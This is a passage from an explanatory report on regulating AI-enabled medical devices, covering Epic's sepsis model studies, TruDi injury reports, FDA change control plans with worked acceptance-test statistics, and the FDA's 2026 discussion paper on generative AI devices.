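A different specification could have exposed part of the problem by prohibiting inputs that record what clinicians did because they suspected sepsis. Anyone with the list of inputs could have seen, without a theorem prover, that antibiotics broke this rule. As with the decimal point key on the infusion pump, the hard part was thinking of the rule. The rule is also hard to apply to blood tests, which doctors order for many reasons.

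### The second version

In 2022 Epic released a second version, which combines many small decision trees and which each hospital can train on its own records. Wong, Currey and colleagues tested it on 227,091 patient encounters at four health systems. At each site they set the threshold so that the model detected 60% of the sepsis cases in the test:

| Health system | Patients with sepsis | AUC | Threshold | Alerts that were right | Median warning |
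|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 4.1% | 0.82 | 14 | 13% | 7.3 hours |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 6.4% | 0.85 | 29 | 26% | 10.3 hours |
| Emory | 3.5% | 0.90 | 37 | 25% | 1.9 hours |
| MetroHealth | 1.8% | 0.92 | 35 | 20% | 4.2 hours |

The new version beat the old one at every site. It also kept an AUC of 0.80 to 0.90 when the researchers used only scores from before the first sign that doctors suspected sepsis. These results support Epic's argument that local tuning matters, although Epic had also changed the type of model and addressed the earlier problems with its method. The thresholds differ so much between hospitals that one copying Emory's setting of 37 could miss many more cases than Emory does.

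The 60% detection rate also leaves out some patients. On Epic's advice, the researchers ignored scores from the first hour if no blood count was available, and excluded patients who developed sepsis during that time. This removed 30% of the sepsis cases at Michigan. If the model detected 60% of the remaining 70%, it gave a usable warning in about 42% of all cases.

Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, ran the second version at the Mass General Brigham hospitals without showing doctors the scores. They judged the same scores against three standard definitions of sepsis. One definition gave 5,832 cases and an AUC of 0.89, another gave 3,881 cases and 0.85, and the third gave 2,366 cases and 0.94. A claim about the model's accuracy therefore means little unless it states which definition was used.

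Under the definition of sepsis used in training, a threshold that balanced missed cases against false alarms flagged 21% of all patients, and about one in nine of those flagged had sepsis. Dutta, McMurry and colleagues conclude that the predictor was not significantly less accurate before doctors recognised the illness. But under the same definition, the AUC dropped from 0.89 to 0.75 when they used only scores from before the first order for lactic acid, a common test in suspected sepsis. The second version may still depend partly on what doctors do, though this comparison may also have involved a different mix of patients.

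Neither study shows that the second version saves lives. Many hospitals had not adopted it by August 2025, when Epic counted 95 organisations using it, with 731 hospitals between them, and more than 100 organisations still using the original.

### Outside the FDA's records

The Epic model did not need FDA review before hospitals used it, and no formal system tracks its safety across sites, according to the Pew Charitable Trusts' *Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Health Care—but Not Without Human Oversight*. Many makers treated such tools as decision support for doctors, a category that US law partly excludes from the definition of a medical device.

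In 2022 the FDA published guidance that counts software as a device if it analyses patient data to detect sepsis and raises an alarm. Epic's tool had no clearance at the time, according to Epstein Becker Green's *Bradley Merrill Thompson Quoted in Software to Predict Risk of Sepsis*. The agency revised the guidance in January 2026 but kept sepsis alarms as an example of a device. The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance* (2026) explains that people rely more on automated advice when they have little time to check it.

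Some competitors have gone through FDA review. In 2024 the agency authorized its first AI tool for sepsis, made by Prenosis, as MedTech Dive reported. In May 2026 the FDA cleared a continuous monitoring system from Bayesian Health. Bayesian Health's founder told MedCity News (2026) that the company had spent years working with the FDA on defining sepsis, testing in varied hospitals and monitoring after release.

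### Reports about TruDi before and after AI

TruDi is a regulated device, so reports about it do reach the FDA. Surgeons use it to operate on the sinuses, which lie close to the brain, the eyes and the carotid arteries. In 2021 Acclarent, then part of Johnson & Johnson, announced that it had added machine learning to TruDi. The new software identifies parts of the patient's anatomy and calculates the shortest valid path between two points the surgeon chooses.

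The device had been on sale for about three years by then. Reuters' *As AI enters the operating room, reports arise of botched surgeries* (2026) found that the FDA had received seven reports of malfunctions and one of an injury in that time, and at least 100 reports of malfunctions and adverse events after the change. According to these reports, at least 10 people were injured between late 2021 and November 2025. Most of these cases allegedly involved wrong information about where the instruments were. One patient reportedly leaked cerebrospinal fluid from the nose, and a surgeon reportedly punctured the base of another's skull. Two patients allegedly had strokes after damage to a major artery.

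Both stroke patients have sued in Texas. The same surgeon operated on Erin Ralph in June 2022 and Donna Fernihough in May 2023. Fernihough's suit alleges that Acclarent set a goal of only 80% accuracy for some of the new technology. Reuters could not verify the allegations, and court orders keep some of the evidence secret. According to the AI Incident Database (2026), Ralph's lawyers asked the court in January 2025 to compel the surgeon, who is not a defendant in her case, to provide evidence. Both suits were ongoing when Reuters published its investigation in February 2026.

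Acclarent denies the allegations and says it distributed the system but did not design or manufacture it. Integra LifeSciences, which bought Acclarent in 2024, told Reuters that the reports show only that a TruDi system was in use when something went wrong. It said there was "no credible evidence" of a causal connection between the system, its AI and any injury.

### What it would take to blame the AI

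The reports do not include the number of operations, so the rise from 8 reports to at least 100 does not show whether problems became more common per operation. Eight reports in three years is about 3 a year, and 100 in about four years is 25 a year. If surgeons also used TruDi nine times as often after 2021, the number of reports per operation barely changed. The FDA may also receive several reports of one event, and surgeons may be more likely to report a problem with a device they know contains AI.

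Even a higher rate per operation would not show that the learned component was responsible, because other parts of the system may have changed at the same time. The FDA's *Class 2 Device Recall TruDi Navigation System* (2023) describes a version of the software that displayed the tip of one instrument, a curette, in the wrong place. The recall notice lists fluid leaks and damage to the base of the skull as possible harms, much like the injuries in the reports. The FDA gave the cause as "Software Design Change", and the record does not mention AI. Nothing links this fault to the two lawsuits, but it shows that TruDi can display an instrument in the wrong place for reasons that may have nothing to do with machine learning.

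Acclarent's description of the AI also covers identifying anatomy and planning a path, and does not mention tracking instruments. To show that the AI caused a particular injury, investigators would need to establish several facts:

1. The screen showed something wrong, which requires a recording of the display and independent evidence of where the instrument really was.
2. The error came from the learned component. Investigators could replay the recorded data with that component switched off, or with the earlier software, and see whether the error disappeared.
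3. The surgeon relied on the wrong information.
4. The injury would probably not have happened otherwise, since surgeons can damage an artery even when the navigation is accurate.

A MAUDE report is usually a short description by someone who could not check any of this. Naming the AI does not make a report stronger proof. According to one filed in 2025, the algorithm in Sonio Detect, a prenatal ultrasound program, mislabeled parts of the fetus. Its owner, Samsung Medison, said the report did not indicate a safety issue.

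Manufacturers often have data that outsiders lack. There were at least 16 reports that Medtronic's AI-assisted heart monitors had failed to recognise abnormal rhythms or pauses. Medtronic reviewed all 16 and concluded that its device had missed only one event. That conclusion may be right, but nobody outside the company can check it. Medtronic attributed some of the other reports to problems with displaying data, but declined to explain fully what had happened in each case.

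### Monitoring that would have given earlier answers

For the Epic model, a silent trial at each hospital before the alerts went live would probably have been enough. Michigan had about 240 sepsis cases a month. At that volume, a measured sensitivity of 33% has a margin of error of about 6 percentage points, so one month would have shown that the model missed most cases. The hospital would have needed to set its definition of sepsis in advance and count only scores from before a doctor acted. Doctors would also have needed to review a sample of untreated patients' records to find cases that the definition left out. If hospitals had published their results, hospitals without data scientists could have learned from them.

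Monitoring is harder once alerts are live because the alerts change what doctors do. An alert may prompt a doctor to order a culture and antibiotics, which count toward the definition of sepsis and so can make the alert look correct. An alert may also lead to treatment that prevents sepsis, which makes a useful alert look false. Wong, Currey and colleagues acknowledge that the first effect could have inflated their results, though they found no significant change in the overall sepsis rate.

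A silent trial would have been less informative for TruDi, because serious injuries are too rare to appear in a month of data. Position errors are easier to study. Before each operation, staff could touch the instrument to a few known points on the patient's head, and the system could record the difference between the true and displayed positions. If the manufacturer collected these measurements along with the software version and the number of operations, it could compare accuracy before and after the AI was added without waiting for injuries. Recordings of each operation would let investigators replay the cases that went wrong.

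Formal verification could also have answered one of the questions about TruDi, because engineers can sometimes prove that one part of a program cannot influence another. If they proved that the learned component never affects the displayed position of an instrument, investigators could rule it out as the cause of a wrong position. They would still have to consider whether it had mislabelled the anatomy or suggested a dangerous path.

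## Approving changes in advance for devices that learn

Epic's second sepsis model was more accurate than its first, and each hospital could train it on its own records. The maker of a regulated device has less freedom to change its model, because the FDA authorizes a particular version after reviewing evidence about that version, and a significant change generally needs a new application. But a learned component that stays the same may become less accurate as patients, scanners and treatments change.

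The difficulty depends on how the model changes:

- A locked model gives the same output for the same input until its maker replaces it.
- With batch retraining, the maker collects new data, trains a new version, tests it and releases it, perhaps once a year.
- A continuously learning model changes during use, without anyone reviewing each change.

*Algorithm Change Protocols in the Regulation of Adaptive Machine Learning–Based Medical Devices* argues that existing rules cause minor problems for models that makers retrain occasionally, but major ones for models that learn in near real time. A model that learns continuously may change between passing a test and reading a patient's scan. Copies in two hospitals could also start to give different results for the same scan.

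It is unclear whether the FDA has authorized any device that keeps learning in use. The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) says the agency "will consider" plans for automatic changes, but does not say whether the agency had accepted one.

### What section 515C allows

In December 2022 Congress added section 515C (21 U.S.C. § 360e–4) to the main US law on medical devices. It lets a manufacturer submit a predetermined change control plan (PCCP) listing changes that would otherwise need a new application. If the FDA authorizes the plan along with the device, the manufacturer can make those changes without one. The FDA explained in a webinar that the section applies to all types of device, though the agency has written separate guidance for AI.

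The device must be safe and effective without the planned changes, so a company cannot win approval for a weak model by promising to improve it. The law also requires a company seeking 510(k) clearance for a later device to compare it with the version of the earlier device that the FDA reviewed, not a version changed under a plan. Otherwise, the company could claim equivalence to a version the agency had never examined.

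The FDA issued its final guidance on predetermined change control plans for AI-enabled devices in December 2024 and a new version in August 2025. In *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*, Brown and Szewczyk (2025) explain that the new version covers what a plan must include, how the FDA reviews it and when a change still needs an application. The new version, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (FDA, 2025), keeps the same three parts of a plan: a description of the changes, a protocol for making and testing them, and an assessment of their impact.

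The guidance is only advice, but an authorized plan is binding. According to the 2024 version, selling a device that departs from its plan would generally break the law, and the FDA could seize the device or seek a court order.

### The three parts of a plan

The description lists each change and the reason for it. The FDA recommends that a plan include only a limited number of specific changes that the maker can test. These could include retraining on more data of the same kind, accepting scans from another make of scanner, or adding the patient's age as an input. The device must keep its intended use, so a plan could not turn a program that detects bleeding into one that detects tumours. The description should also state how often changes will happen, whether software will make them automatically, and whether every hospital will receive the same version.

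The protocol describes how the company will collect data, retrain the model, evaluate it and release the update. It must set the acceptance criteria in advance. The test data should be independent of the training data and should generally come from different hospitals.

The impact assessment covers the benefits and risks of each change, and how the tests will control those risks. For example, retraining on images from a new scanner might improve results on that scanner but worsen them on older ones, so the protocol should include tests on both.

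Once the FDA has authorized the plan, the company runs the tests itself and keeps the results in its own records. The agency does not intend to review the adequacy of those changes again, even if the company later applies to make a different change. The FDA therefore has to make sure the acceptance criteria are good before it sees any of the new versions.

### A worked acceptance test

Suppose a company has a program that detects bleeding in brain scans, and its plan allows retraining. Each new version must have a lower 95% confidence bound on sensitivity of at least 87%. This threshold is only for illustration. If the program finds a proportion *p* of *n* scans with a bleed, a simple formula for the bound is:

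*lower bound = p − 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n)*

The retrained version finds 372 of 400 bleeds, or 93%. The square root is 0.0128, and the lower bound is 93% − 2.5% = 90.5%, so the new version passes.

Suppose the plan applies the same criterion to children, who account for about 50 of the bleeds, and the program again finds about 93%. The standard error is 0.036 and the lower bound is about 86%, so the new version fails. The program may be just as good for children as for adults, but 50 cases are too few to show that its sensitivity is at least 87%.

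The simple formula also sets the lower bound too high for small samples. The Wilson method, a common alternative, gives lower bounds of 90.1% for the whole group and 82.5% for the children. If sensitivity stays at 93%, the company needs about 70 children with bleeds to pass using the simple formula and about 120 using the Wilson method. A plan should therefore specify the formula as well as the threshold.

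The plan should also name the subgroups. Suppose the program finds 335 of 350 bleeds in adults but only 37 of 50 in children. The total is still 372 of 400, so the program passes the overall test with the same lower bound of 90.5%, even though it misses about a quarter of the bleeds in children. If the company could choose its subgroups after seeing the results, it could leave children out.

Repeated attempts also make a false pass more likely. A version whose true sensitivity is exactly 87% should pass a well-calibrated test about 2.5% of the time. If the company tried 20 such versions, each on new cases, the chance of at least one passing would be 1 − 0.975<sup>20</sup>, or about 40%. The protocol should limit the number of attempts or make the criterion stricter after each one.

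A company could add formal verification to these tests. For an insulin controller, the protocol could require a proof that more insulin never raises the network's predicted glucose. This check would have rejected two of the three networks that Kushner and colleagues trained, although all three were about equally accurate. The company would have to repeat this proof each time it retrained the network. It would not have to repeat a proof about a separate dose guard, so that kind of proof would be especially useful for a model that updates itself.

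### An update to Fibresolve

Imvaria's Fibresolve has such a plan. It analyses chest CT scans for signs of idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis (IPF), a disease that scars the lungs. IPF can be hard to distinguish from more than 200 other lung diseases, and doctors sometimes need a surgical biopsy to diagnose it. The FDA authorized Fibresolve in 2024 through its De Novo route, which is for devices with no equivalent on the market.

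*Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System* (Tahamtani-Omran, Kalra and colleagues, 2026) describes an update under the plan. Some of the researchers work for Imvaria. Version 1 used only the scan. Version 2 adds a second network that also uses the patient's age, sex and forced vital capacity (the amount of air a person can breathe out after a full breath). If any of these three is missing, the program uses version 1.

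The new version had to show a sensitivity above 30% and a specificity above 80%, the same requirements as for the original device. It also had to show that neither figure had fallen by 10 percentage points or more. The researchers ran both versions on the 300 patients from the original study:

| | Version 1 | Version 2 | Change (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Found among 83 patients with IPF | 34 (41.0%) | 37 (44.6%) | +3.6 points (−1.2 to +9.1) |
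| Correctly negative among 217 others | 188 (86.6%) | 191 (88.0%) | +1.4 points (−0.5 to +3.7) |

Version 2 passed, which shows that it is unlikely to be much worse than version 1. The result does not show that version 2 is better, because both intervals include zero. The two versions disagreed on only ten patients.

To meet the 30% requirement, a version has to find about 33 of the 83 patients (40%), only one fewer than version 1 found. With fewer, it can't show at the usual 5% significance level that its sensitivity is above 30%.

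The 10-point margin is harder to justify. The company based it on the lower end of version 1's confidence interval, which was 31% for sensitivity, 10 points below the measured 41%. The margin therefore reflects the size of the original study, not how many extra missed diagnoses would be acceptable. A study with a quarter as many patients would have had an interval about twice as wide, and the same method would have given a margin of about 20 points.

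If a company compares each version only with the previous one, a series of small losses could each fall within the margin and add up to a large one. Comparing every version with the original, as Imvaria did here, prevents this, and so does a fixed minimum like the 30% requirement.

Testing both versions on the same 300 patients made the comparison more precise, because any difference had to come from the software. But if developers keep using one test set, they may favour changes that happen to suit those patients. The scans came from registries and trials that enrolled patients between 2005 and 2018, so the test cannot show how well either version works on newer scanners.

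The results for small subgroups were inconclusive, like those for the children in the worked example. The program found five of the only eight IPF patients who lacked the lung measurement that version 2 needs, and the confidence interval for sensitivity was 31% to 86%. Among patients whose lungs still worked well, each version found only 11.8% of the IPF cases, so the extra inputs did not help detect early disease.

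The labels in Fibresolve's test were much better than those used for Epic's sepsis model. A panel of specialists had made each diagnosis, and tissue from surgery was available for 94.7% of patients. Without good labels, one bad version after another can pass an acceptance test. If Epic had used its original definition of sepsis in such a test, a retrained model could have passed by detecting doctors' orders for antibiotics.

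### How many devices have plans

Few AI-enabled devices have a predetermined change control plan, but published counts disagree. *Use and Public Reporting of Predetermined Change Control Plans* (Dabek, Bourgeois and colleagues, 2026) covers devices authorized from 2023 to 2025. It found plans for 43 of 794 devices, or 5.4%, according to Eglovitch (2026) in *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices*.

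*Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* gives a higher share for 2024 alone, 28 of 168 devices, or 16.7%. The most recent count, in *Evaluating Transparency of Predetermined Change Control Plans in FDA-Cleared Radiology AI Devices*, is 170 devices with plans across all medical specialties through April 2026, but this total apparently includes devices without AI. In radiology, 34 of the 37 devices with plans used AI, and the FDA cleared 22 of those 34 in 2025.

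These figures cannot all be right if they count the same thing. The 28 devices from 2024 and the 22 radiology devices from 2025 already total 50, more than the 43 that Dabek and colleagues found over three years. Inconsistent FDA records may be part of the reason. For 9 of the 34 radiology devices, the agency's database did not match the device's public summary, and the researchers had to resolve the difference by hand.

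Dabek and colleagues call the low use of plans a possible "missed opportunity" and say that the barriers are still unknown. Many makers may not expect to change their models often enough to justify writing a plan. A plan is useful only for changes that would otherwise need a new application, and the maker has to design the tests before it knows which changes it will want.

### Monitoring after release

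An acceptance test shows only how a new version performs on stored cases, so someone has to keep measuring how it performs in hospitals. The FDA's January 2025 draft guidance, *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions*, covers AI-enabled devices from design to use. RAPS's *FDA issues draft guidance* quotes the agency as saying that the draft advises applicants on how and when to describe their monitoring plans.

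The draft was still not final in October 2026. *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* (Taylor, 2026) reports that the FDA's top priorities for the 2027 fiscal year included finalizing it and drafting guidance on generative AI.

In September 2025 the FDA asked for public comment on how to measure the performance of AI-enabled devices in use, including how to detect and respond to a decline. The request placed no new duties on manufacturers.

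Monitoring, like the original test, requires correct diagnoses to compare with the program's answers, and for many patients these arrive months later or never. Tracking the inputs is simpler. If the average brightness of the scans suddenly changes, someone may have replaced a scanner, and hospital staff can investigate before they know whether any diagnoses were wrong. Checking the audio sampling rate in this way would have caught the fault in the Emano Flow urine-flow app.

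### Rules in the EU and the UK

The European Union regulates these devices under two laws. Its 2017 device regulation puts most AI tools that support diagnosis in Class IIa or IIb, as *A Reproducible and Explainable Deep Learning Framework for Dermoscopic Image Analysis* notes. An independent organisation has to assess devices in these classes before sale, and manufacturers generally have to submit significant changes to it. The 2017 regulation has no procedure like the one in section 515C.

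The AI Act, in force since August 2024, allows for planned changes. A "substantial modification" to a high-risk system normally requires a new assessment. However, changes to a system that continues to learn after sale do not count as substantial if the maker specified them in advance and the first assessment covered them. This resembles an American plan, but the maker must still comply with the device regulation. A change that needs no new assessment under the AI Act could therefore still need one as a change to a medical device.

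The AI Act's duties for high-risk systems do not apply yet. According to The National Law Review, an amendment in force since July 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. The later date applies to AI in products already covered by their own safety laws, such as medical devices.

In the UK, the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) has been testing possible rules with manufacturers through its AI Airlock programme. The *AI Airlock Sandbox Programme Report* describes a pilot that received 40 applications, accepted five and completed four. In *How the AI Airlock is charting a path for regulating AI* (2025), the agency concluded that guidance on continuous monitoring would help to detect declining performance and users' over-reliance on a device before patients are harmed.

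A second phase began in April 2025, with 51 applicants. According to MHRA's *Advancing AI regulation in healthcare* (2026), one of the phase's three main subjects was how to manage devices through change control plans and monitoring. The agency concluded that devices should be regulated throughout their lives. The phase also produced recommendations for guidance on change control plans and for clinically based acceptance thresholds. Fibresolve's 10-point margin would be hard to defend by that standard because it came from a confidence interval.

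These findings come from a small number of volunteers, and MHRA's *AI Airlock Sandbox Phase 2 Programme Report* is not formal guidance. The International Medical Device Regulators Forum's 2026 guidance on change control plans may make national rules more uniform. Medmarc's *IMDRF Posts Guidance for Predetermined Change Control Plans* (2026) says this is the guidance's aim, but that it covers only software.

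### Unforeseen changes and unpublished results

Critics object that a plan covers only what its writers foresaw. Singh, who blogs about AI, calls it "a scoping exercise written in advance", limited to changes an engineer defined long before knowing what users would want. *Regulating digital surgery to balance safety and innovation*, a white paper from a surgeons' society, defends plans, arguing that sending every improvement back to the FDA would create bottlenecks and delay benefits to patients.

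Singh is right about the limits of a plan, but the FDA needs those limits to review it. A plan to make "any improvement" would give the agency nothing specific to judge, such as whether 400 cases are enough to test a retrained bleed detector. A company that wants to make an unforeseen change can still submit a new application.

A planned change with an unexpected effect is more dangerous. In conventional software, for example, the Ivenix pump update corrected missing battery warnings but introduced false battery alarms. Retraining can have similar effects because it adjusts the whole model and can change its answers for patients it wasn't meant to affect. Acceptance tests catch such an effect only if they include enough of those patients.

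Outsiders can rarely check whether a plan is working. *Evaluating Transparency of Predetermined Change Control Plans in FDA-Cleared Radiology AI Devices* reports that the public summaries of the 34 radiology devices did not mention continuous monitoring or the drop in performance that would trigger retraining. The researchers want the FDA to require standard reporting of these details before it authorizes a plan. The plans themselves may contain these details, since the FDA lets companies keep trade secrets out of public documents. Eglovitch reports that 72% of the plans studied by Dabek and colleagues publicly covered all four elements the team looked for: the changes, the protocol, the impact and how the company would notify users.

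Coleman (2025), in *Targeted Postmarket Surveillance*, argues for concentrating extra monitoring on AI devices that are both unpredictable and capable of seriously harming patients, rather than applying it to every AI device. This would reduce the cost of monitoring, but it does not settle who should see the results. The researchers who exposed the weaknesses of the Epic sepsis model needed access to patient records.

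Companies could publish much more without revealing how their models work. For each version, they could list the number of test cases, the number the model got right and the same figures for each subgroup in the plan. Anyone could then calculate the lower bounds and see whether the new version had passed.

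## The FDA's 2026 discussion paper on generative AI devices

*Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, an FDA discussion paper from 18 August 2026, is about how to regulate devices that use AI to produce text or images on request. Many of these devices will rely on a general-purpose model, such as a large language model, built by another company. Patients can type almost anything into the device, it may answer the same question differently on different days, and the other company may change the model. This makes it harder to use a predetermined change control plan, which suits a device whose maker can list future changes and test each one.

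The paper requests comments and is neither a rule nor draft guidance. The FDA left open whether it has the legal authority to do everything the paper discusses. Rules may be a long way off, even though draft guidance is among the agency's priorities for the 2027 fiscal year. A summary by the law firm Covington, *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), notes that the agency published a discussion paper on AI devices in 2019 and the main guidance only years later.

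### Two axes of risk

The FDA suggests rating each function of a device by how independently it acts and by how much harm could follow if someone relied on a wrong output. The least independent functions only give information, such as a patient's risk of heart disease. Functions at the next level direct someone to act, those above them act under a clinician's supervision, and the most independent act alone.

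The examples below come from *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026), a detailed account by Innolitics, a consultancy that helps companies obtain FDA clearance.

| Function | How it acts | Harm if wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Suggests hydrocortisone for poison ivy | Advises | Lower |
| Advises whether chest pain needs emergency care | Advises | Higher |
| Advises how to adjust long-acting insulin | Advises | Higher |
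| Prescribes antibiotics for confirmed strep throat | Acts alone | Lower |
| Starts orders for a clot-dissolving drug after a stroke | Acts alone | Higher |

Neither scale measures how often the device is wrong. IEC 62304's safety classes don't either, because they assume the software will fail. A function's position on the two scales would determine how much evidence the maker needs, and that evidence would have to show how often errors occur. Covington notes that the FDA has not said how much evidence each position requires, or how positions relate to its existing Classes I to III.

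Makers could not lower a function's rating just by rewording its answers. According to Hall Render's *FDA Seeks Input on the Future of GenAI-Enabled Medical Device Oversight* (2026), the FDA thinks an answer can direct a patient without words like "should" or "recommend", for example by being specific and personal, even if it adds "talk to your doctor". The FDA would also judge realistic conversations as a whole, because a conversation can become more directive as it goes on. For example, a patient might start by asking what a drug does and end by asking whether to skip tonight's dose.

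The agency would also count unnecessary alarms as harm. A chatbot that sent everyone to the emergency department would never miss a heart attack, just as the vancomycin network could satisfy its safety property by never giving the drug.

### An exam for devices

Nobody can test every question a patient might ask. The FDA compares this with training doctors, who qualify without facing every possible case. It is considering a "competency-based" approach, in which a device would first take a broad set of tests without patients. Innolitics lists ten elements in four groups:

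- **Safety:** recognising emergencies, staying within the device's purpose when users try to push it outside, and admitting uncertainty.
- **Clinical skill:** medical knowledge, asking the right follow-up questions, calculating doses and communicating clearly.
- **Generalizability:** giving consistent answers when someone rewords a question, and working equally well for different groups of patients.
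- **Acting as an agent:** planning safely, noticing when a software tool has failed and getting human approval before irreversible steps.

The maker would test the finished device, not just the general-purpose model. This makes sense because instructions, filters and connected databases can change what the patient sees.

Passing an exam is weaker evidence of competence for a language model than for a doctor. A doctor who passes has also spent years treating patients under supervision, and examiners know roughly what a pass implies about skills they did not test. They have much less reason to infer untested skills in a language model, which may answer a difficult question correctly and then fail an easier one. Public test questions may also have been in the model's training data, so a high score could partly reflect memorization, a problem the FDA acknowledges.

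Grading the answers is also difficult. Where no single answer is correct, the FDA suggests comparing the device with a panel's consensus or with a "median clinician". But a device that matches the median clinician on average could still make the same mistake with every patient who describes a symptom in a certain way. The FDA would allow another language model to grade the answers if it is independent of the device's maker and the developer of the device's model. The grader would also need to make different mistakes from the device, since two models trained on the same outdated advice might agree on a wrong answer.

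After these tests, the maker would confirm the results in conditions closer to real care. The FDA describes five options, from running the device on past cases to a prospective study, which it says not every device would need. One option is "shadow deployment", in which the device runs in a working hospital but nobody treating patients sees its output. A silent trial of this kind would probably have exposed the Epic Sepsis Model's weakness within a month.

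Shadow deployment is less useful for a chatbot that talks to patients. A patient's next message depends on the last reply, so a chatbot whose replies are hidden cannot hold a real conversation. Another of the FDA's options is to have trained actors play patients, which allows a full conversation but covers far fewer cases.

### Less testing before sale, more monitoring after

The FDA also asks whether it should accept more uncertainty before sale if the maker monitors the device more closely afterwards. Makers could repeat the original tests, have clinicians review samples of real conversations, or watch for changes in the device's inputs and outputs.

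Innolitics strongly favours this trade, arguing that a study before sale captures one version of a device at one time, while monitoring catches failures nobody could have predicted. This is true of some failures, such as those caused by a later change to the model. But Innolitics also says that any serious manufacturer would monitor its device anyway. If so, reducing the tests before sale would leave less evidence overall, unless the FDA gained access to monitoring data it would not otherwise see.

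Monitoring can also be slow to find rare errors. Suppose a chatbot gives a dangerous answer in 1 of every 1,000 conversations, and patients have 100,000 conversations with it each month. If clinicians review 300 random conversations a month, they have a 74% chance (0.999<sup>300</sup>) of seeing no dangerous answer in a given month. On average they would take about four months to see one, and by then the chatbot would have given nearly 400 dangerous answers.

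Reviewing 3,000 conversations a month would give a 95% chance of seeing a dangerous answer in the first month, but about 100 patients would still have received one. Reviewers could do better by concentrating on risky subjects such as chest pain. But monitoring finds such errors only after patients have been exposed to them, so where a single wrong answer could kill, it is a poor substitute for earlier tests.

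### Software of unknown provenance

Device makers have long used software they did not write, such as a commercial operating system in a pump. IEC 62304 uses the term "software of unknown provenance" (SOUP) for generally available software not developed for medical devices, and for older software without adequate development records. The device maker remains responsible for the whole device, including the parts it cannot inspect.

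For software in classes B and C, the standard gives the maker several duties. They are much easier to carry out for an operating system than for a language model that runs on its supplier's computers:

| Device maker's duty | Operating system in a pump | Language model run by its supplier |
|---|---|---|
| Identify the exact version | The maker keeps its own copy | The supplier may change the model without changing its name |
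| State what the device needs from it | Run each task on time | Answer patients correctly, which is hard to specify |
| Review any published list of known faults | The list describes particular bugs | Test scores seldom reveal which questions the model gets wrong |
| Plan for upgrades | The maker tests a new version, then installs it | The supplier may switch versions or retire the old one first |

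A device maker could avoid unannounced changes by running its own copy of a downloadable model. It would still have to test the model to find its weaknesses, because inspecting the model's weights would not explain its answers.

The FDA asks how device makers should detect and respond to changes in models hosted by the supplier. Covington suggests contracts and technical controls as possibilities. A contract could require the supplier to keep a version available for a fixed period and give notice before replacing it. Innolitics proposed in 2024 that makers rerun their tests every night to catch unannounced changes. These tests would detect a broad decline in performance, but they would miss an update that made the model wrong about one drug interaction if no test question covered it.

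According to Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), the FDA is considering a range of requirements for changes to a device. The maker might only need to keep internal records for some changes, but might need the agency's authorization before making others.

Another idea is a voluntary "master file", in which the model's developer would give the FDA confidential information. Innolitics says the file could include the sources of the training data, known failures in health care and promises to announce updates. Brigid DeCoursey Bondoc, a lawyer quoted in Morrison Foerster's *4 questions about the FDA's approach to generative AI* (2026), compares it to a system for drugs. A company that makes gel capsules may want to keep its recipe secret, but the FDA needs the recipe to assess a drug sold in those capsules.

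The file would not authorise the model for any medical use, and Applied Clinical Trials (2026) reports that device makers would still have to demonstrate safety and effectiveness. But the FDA could read about the model's known failures while the device maker, which has to analyse the risks, might never see them. The FDA also recognises that developers may see little reason to take part.

### What commenters want

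The FDA received more than 500 comments, according to *GenAI*, an article from RAPS, a society for regulatory professionals. In *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026), the U.S. Chamber of Commerce supports using two scales but objects that they are vague. It argues that without objective criteria and worked examples, two companies could rate similar devices differently. It also warns against sharp boundaries, because companies might design a device to fall just below one instead of making it safer.

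The Chamber, whose members include device makers and developers of general-purpose models, does not want the FDA to treat tools for patients as riskier by default. It contrasts a tool that gathers information for a future appointment with one that recommends an immediate change of medication. Those tools carry different risks, but they also differ in how strongly they direct the patient. A better comparison would be the same medication advice shown to a patient and to a doctor. The doctor is more likely to notice a mistake, which supports the FDA's concern.

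The Chamber objects more strongly to the word "competency". It wants tests of the specific tasks a device will perform and a clear account of where the device is unreliable, so that nobody mistakes a good score for general medical ability. Some researchers are more comfortable comparing the devices to doctors. Innolitics notes that the FDA drew on a licensing framework for AI that Bergman, Wachter and Emanuel published in *JAMA* in 2026.

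Groups representing doctors and hospitals want technology companies to be responsible for the safety and performance of generative AI devices. They argue that the companies are best equipped to evaluate the devices, as Vaidya (2026) reports in *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices*. The American Medical Association has called for risk-based oversight that protects patients and supports responsible innovation.

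Makers know more about their devices than a doctor can learn from using them, but they may not know how those devices perform in each hospital. The Epic Sepsis Model's accuracy, for example, varied widely between hospitals. A maker could be responsible for correcting a device and still depend on hospitals to report its errors.

Similar disagreements appeared when the FDA asked in 2025 how to monitor AI-enabled devices already in use. MedTech Dive reported that patients wanted stronger reporting after sale, medical groups wanted manufacturers to do the reporting, and device companies wanted the FDA to rely on its existing rules. In another earlier consultation, the device makers' association AdvaMed opposed using outside laboratories to check generative AI products. It argued that such laboratories could duplicate the FDA's work and might not understand how each product is used, according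 to RAPS's *Stakeholders disagree over FDA's regulatory approach*. In its 2026 paper, the FDA nevertheless asks whether independent organisations could run some of the tests.

### UpDoc and its insulin instructions

At least one authorized device appears to use a large language model. On 23 December 2025, the FDA cleared UpDoc, an app that helps adults with type 2 diabetes follow an insulin plan set by their doctor. According to the law firm McGuireWoods, UpDoc's maker described it in June 2026 as the first medical device software with language models that talk to patients.

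Other sources suggest that no authorized device uses generative AI. The Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* counts about 1,450 authorized AI-enabled devices and finds no apparent generative AI among them. MedTech Dive wrote after the discussion paper came out that no device on the market used generative AI "in a regulated way". The sources may disagree because the FDA's *510(k) Substantial Equivalence Determination Decision Summary* for UpDoc mentions a "Conversation Service" but never a language model.

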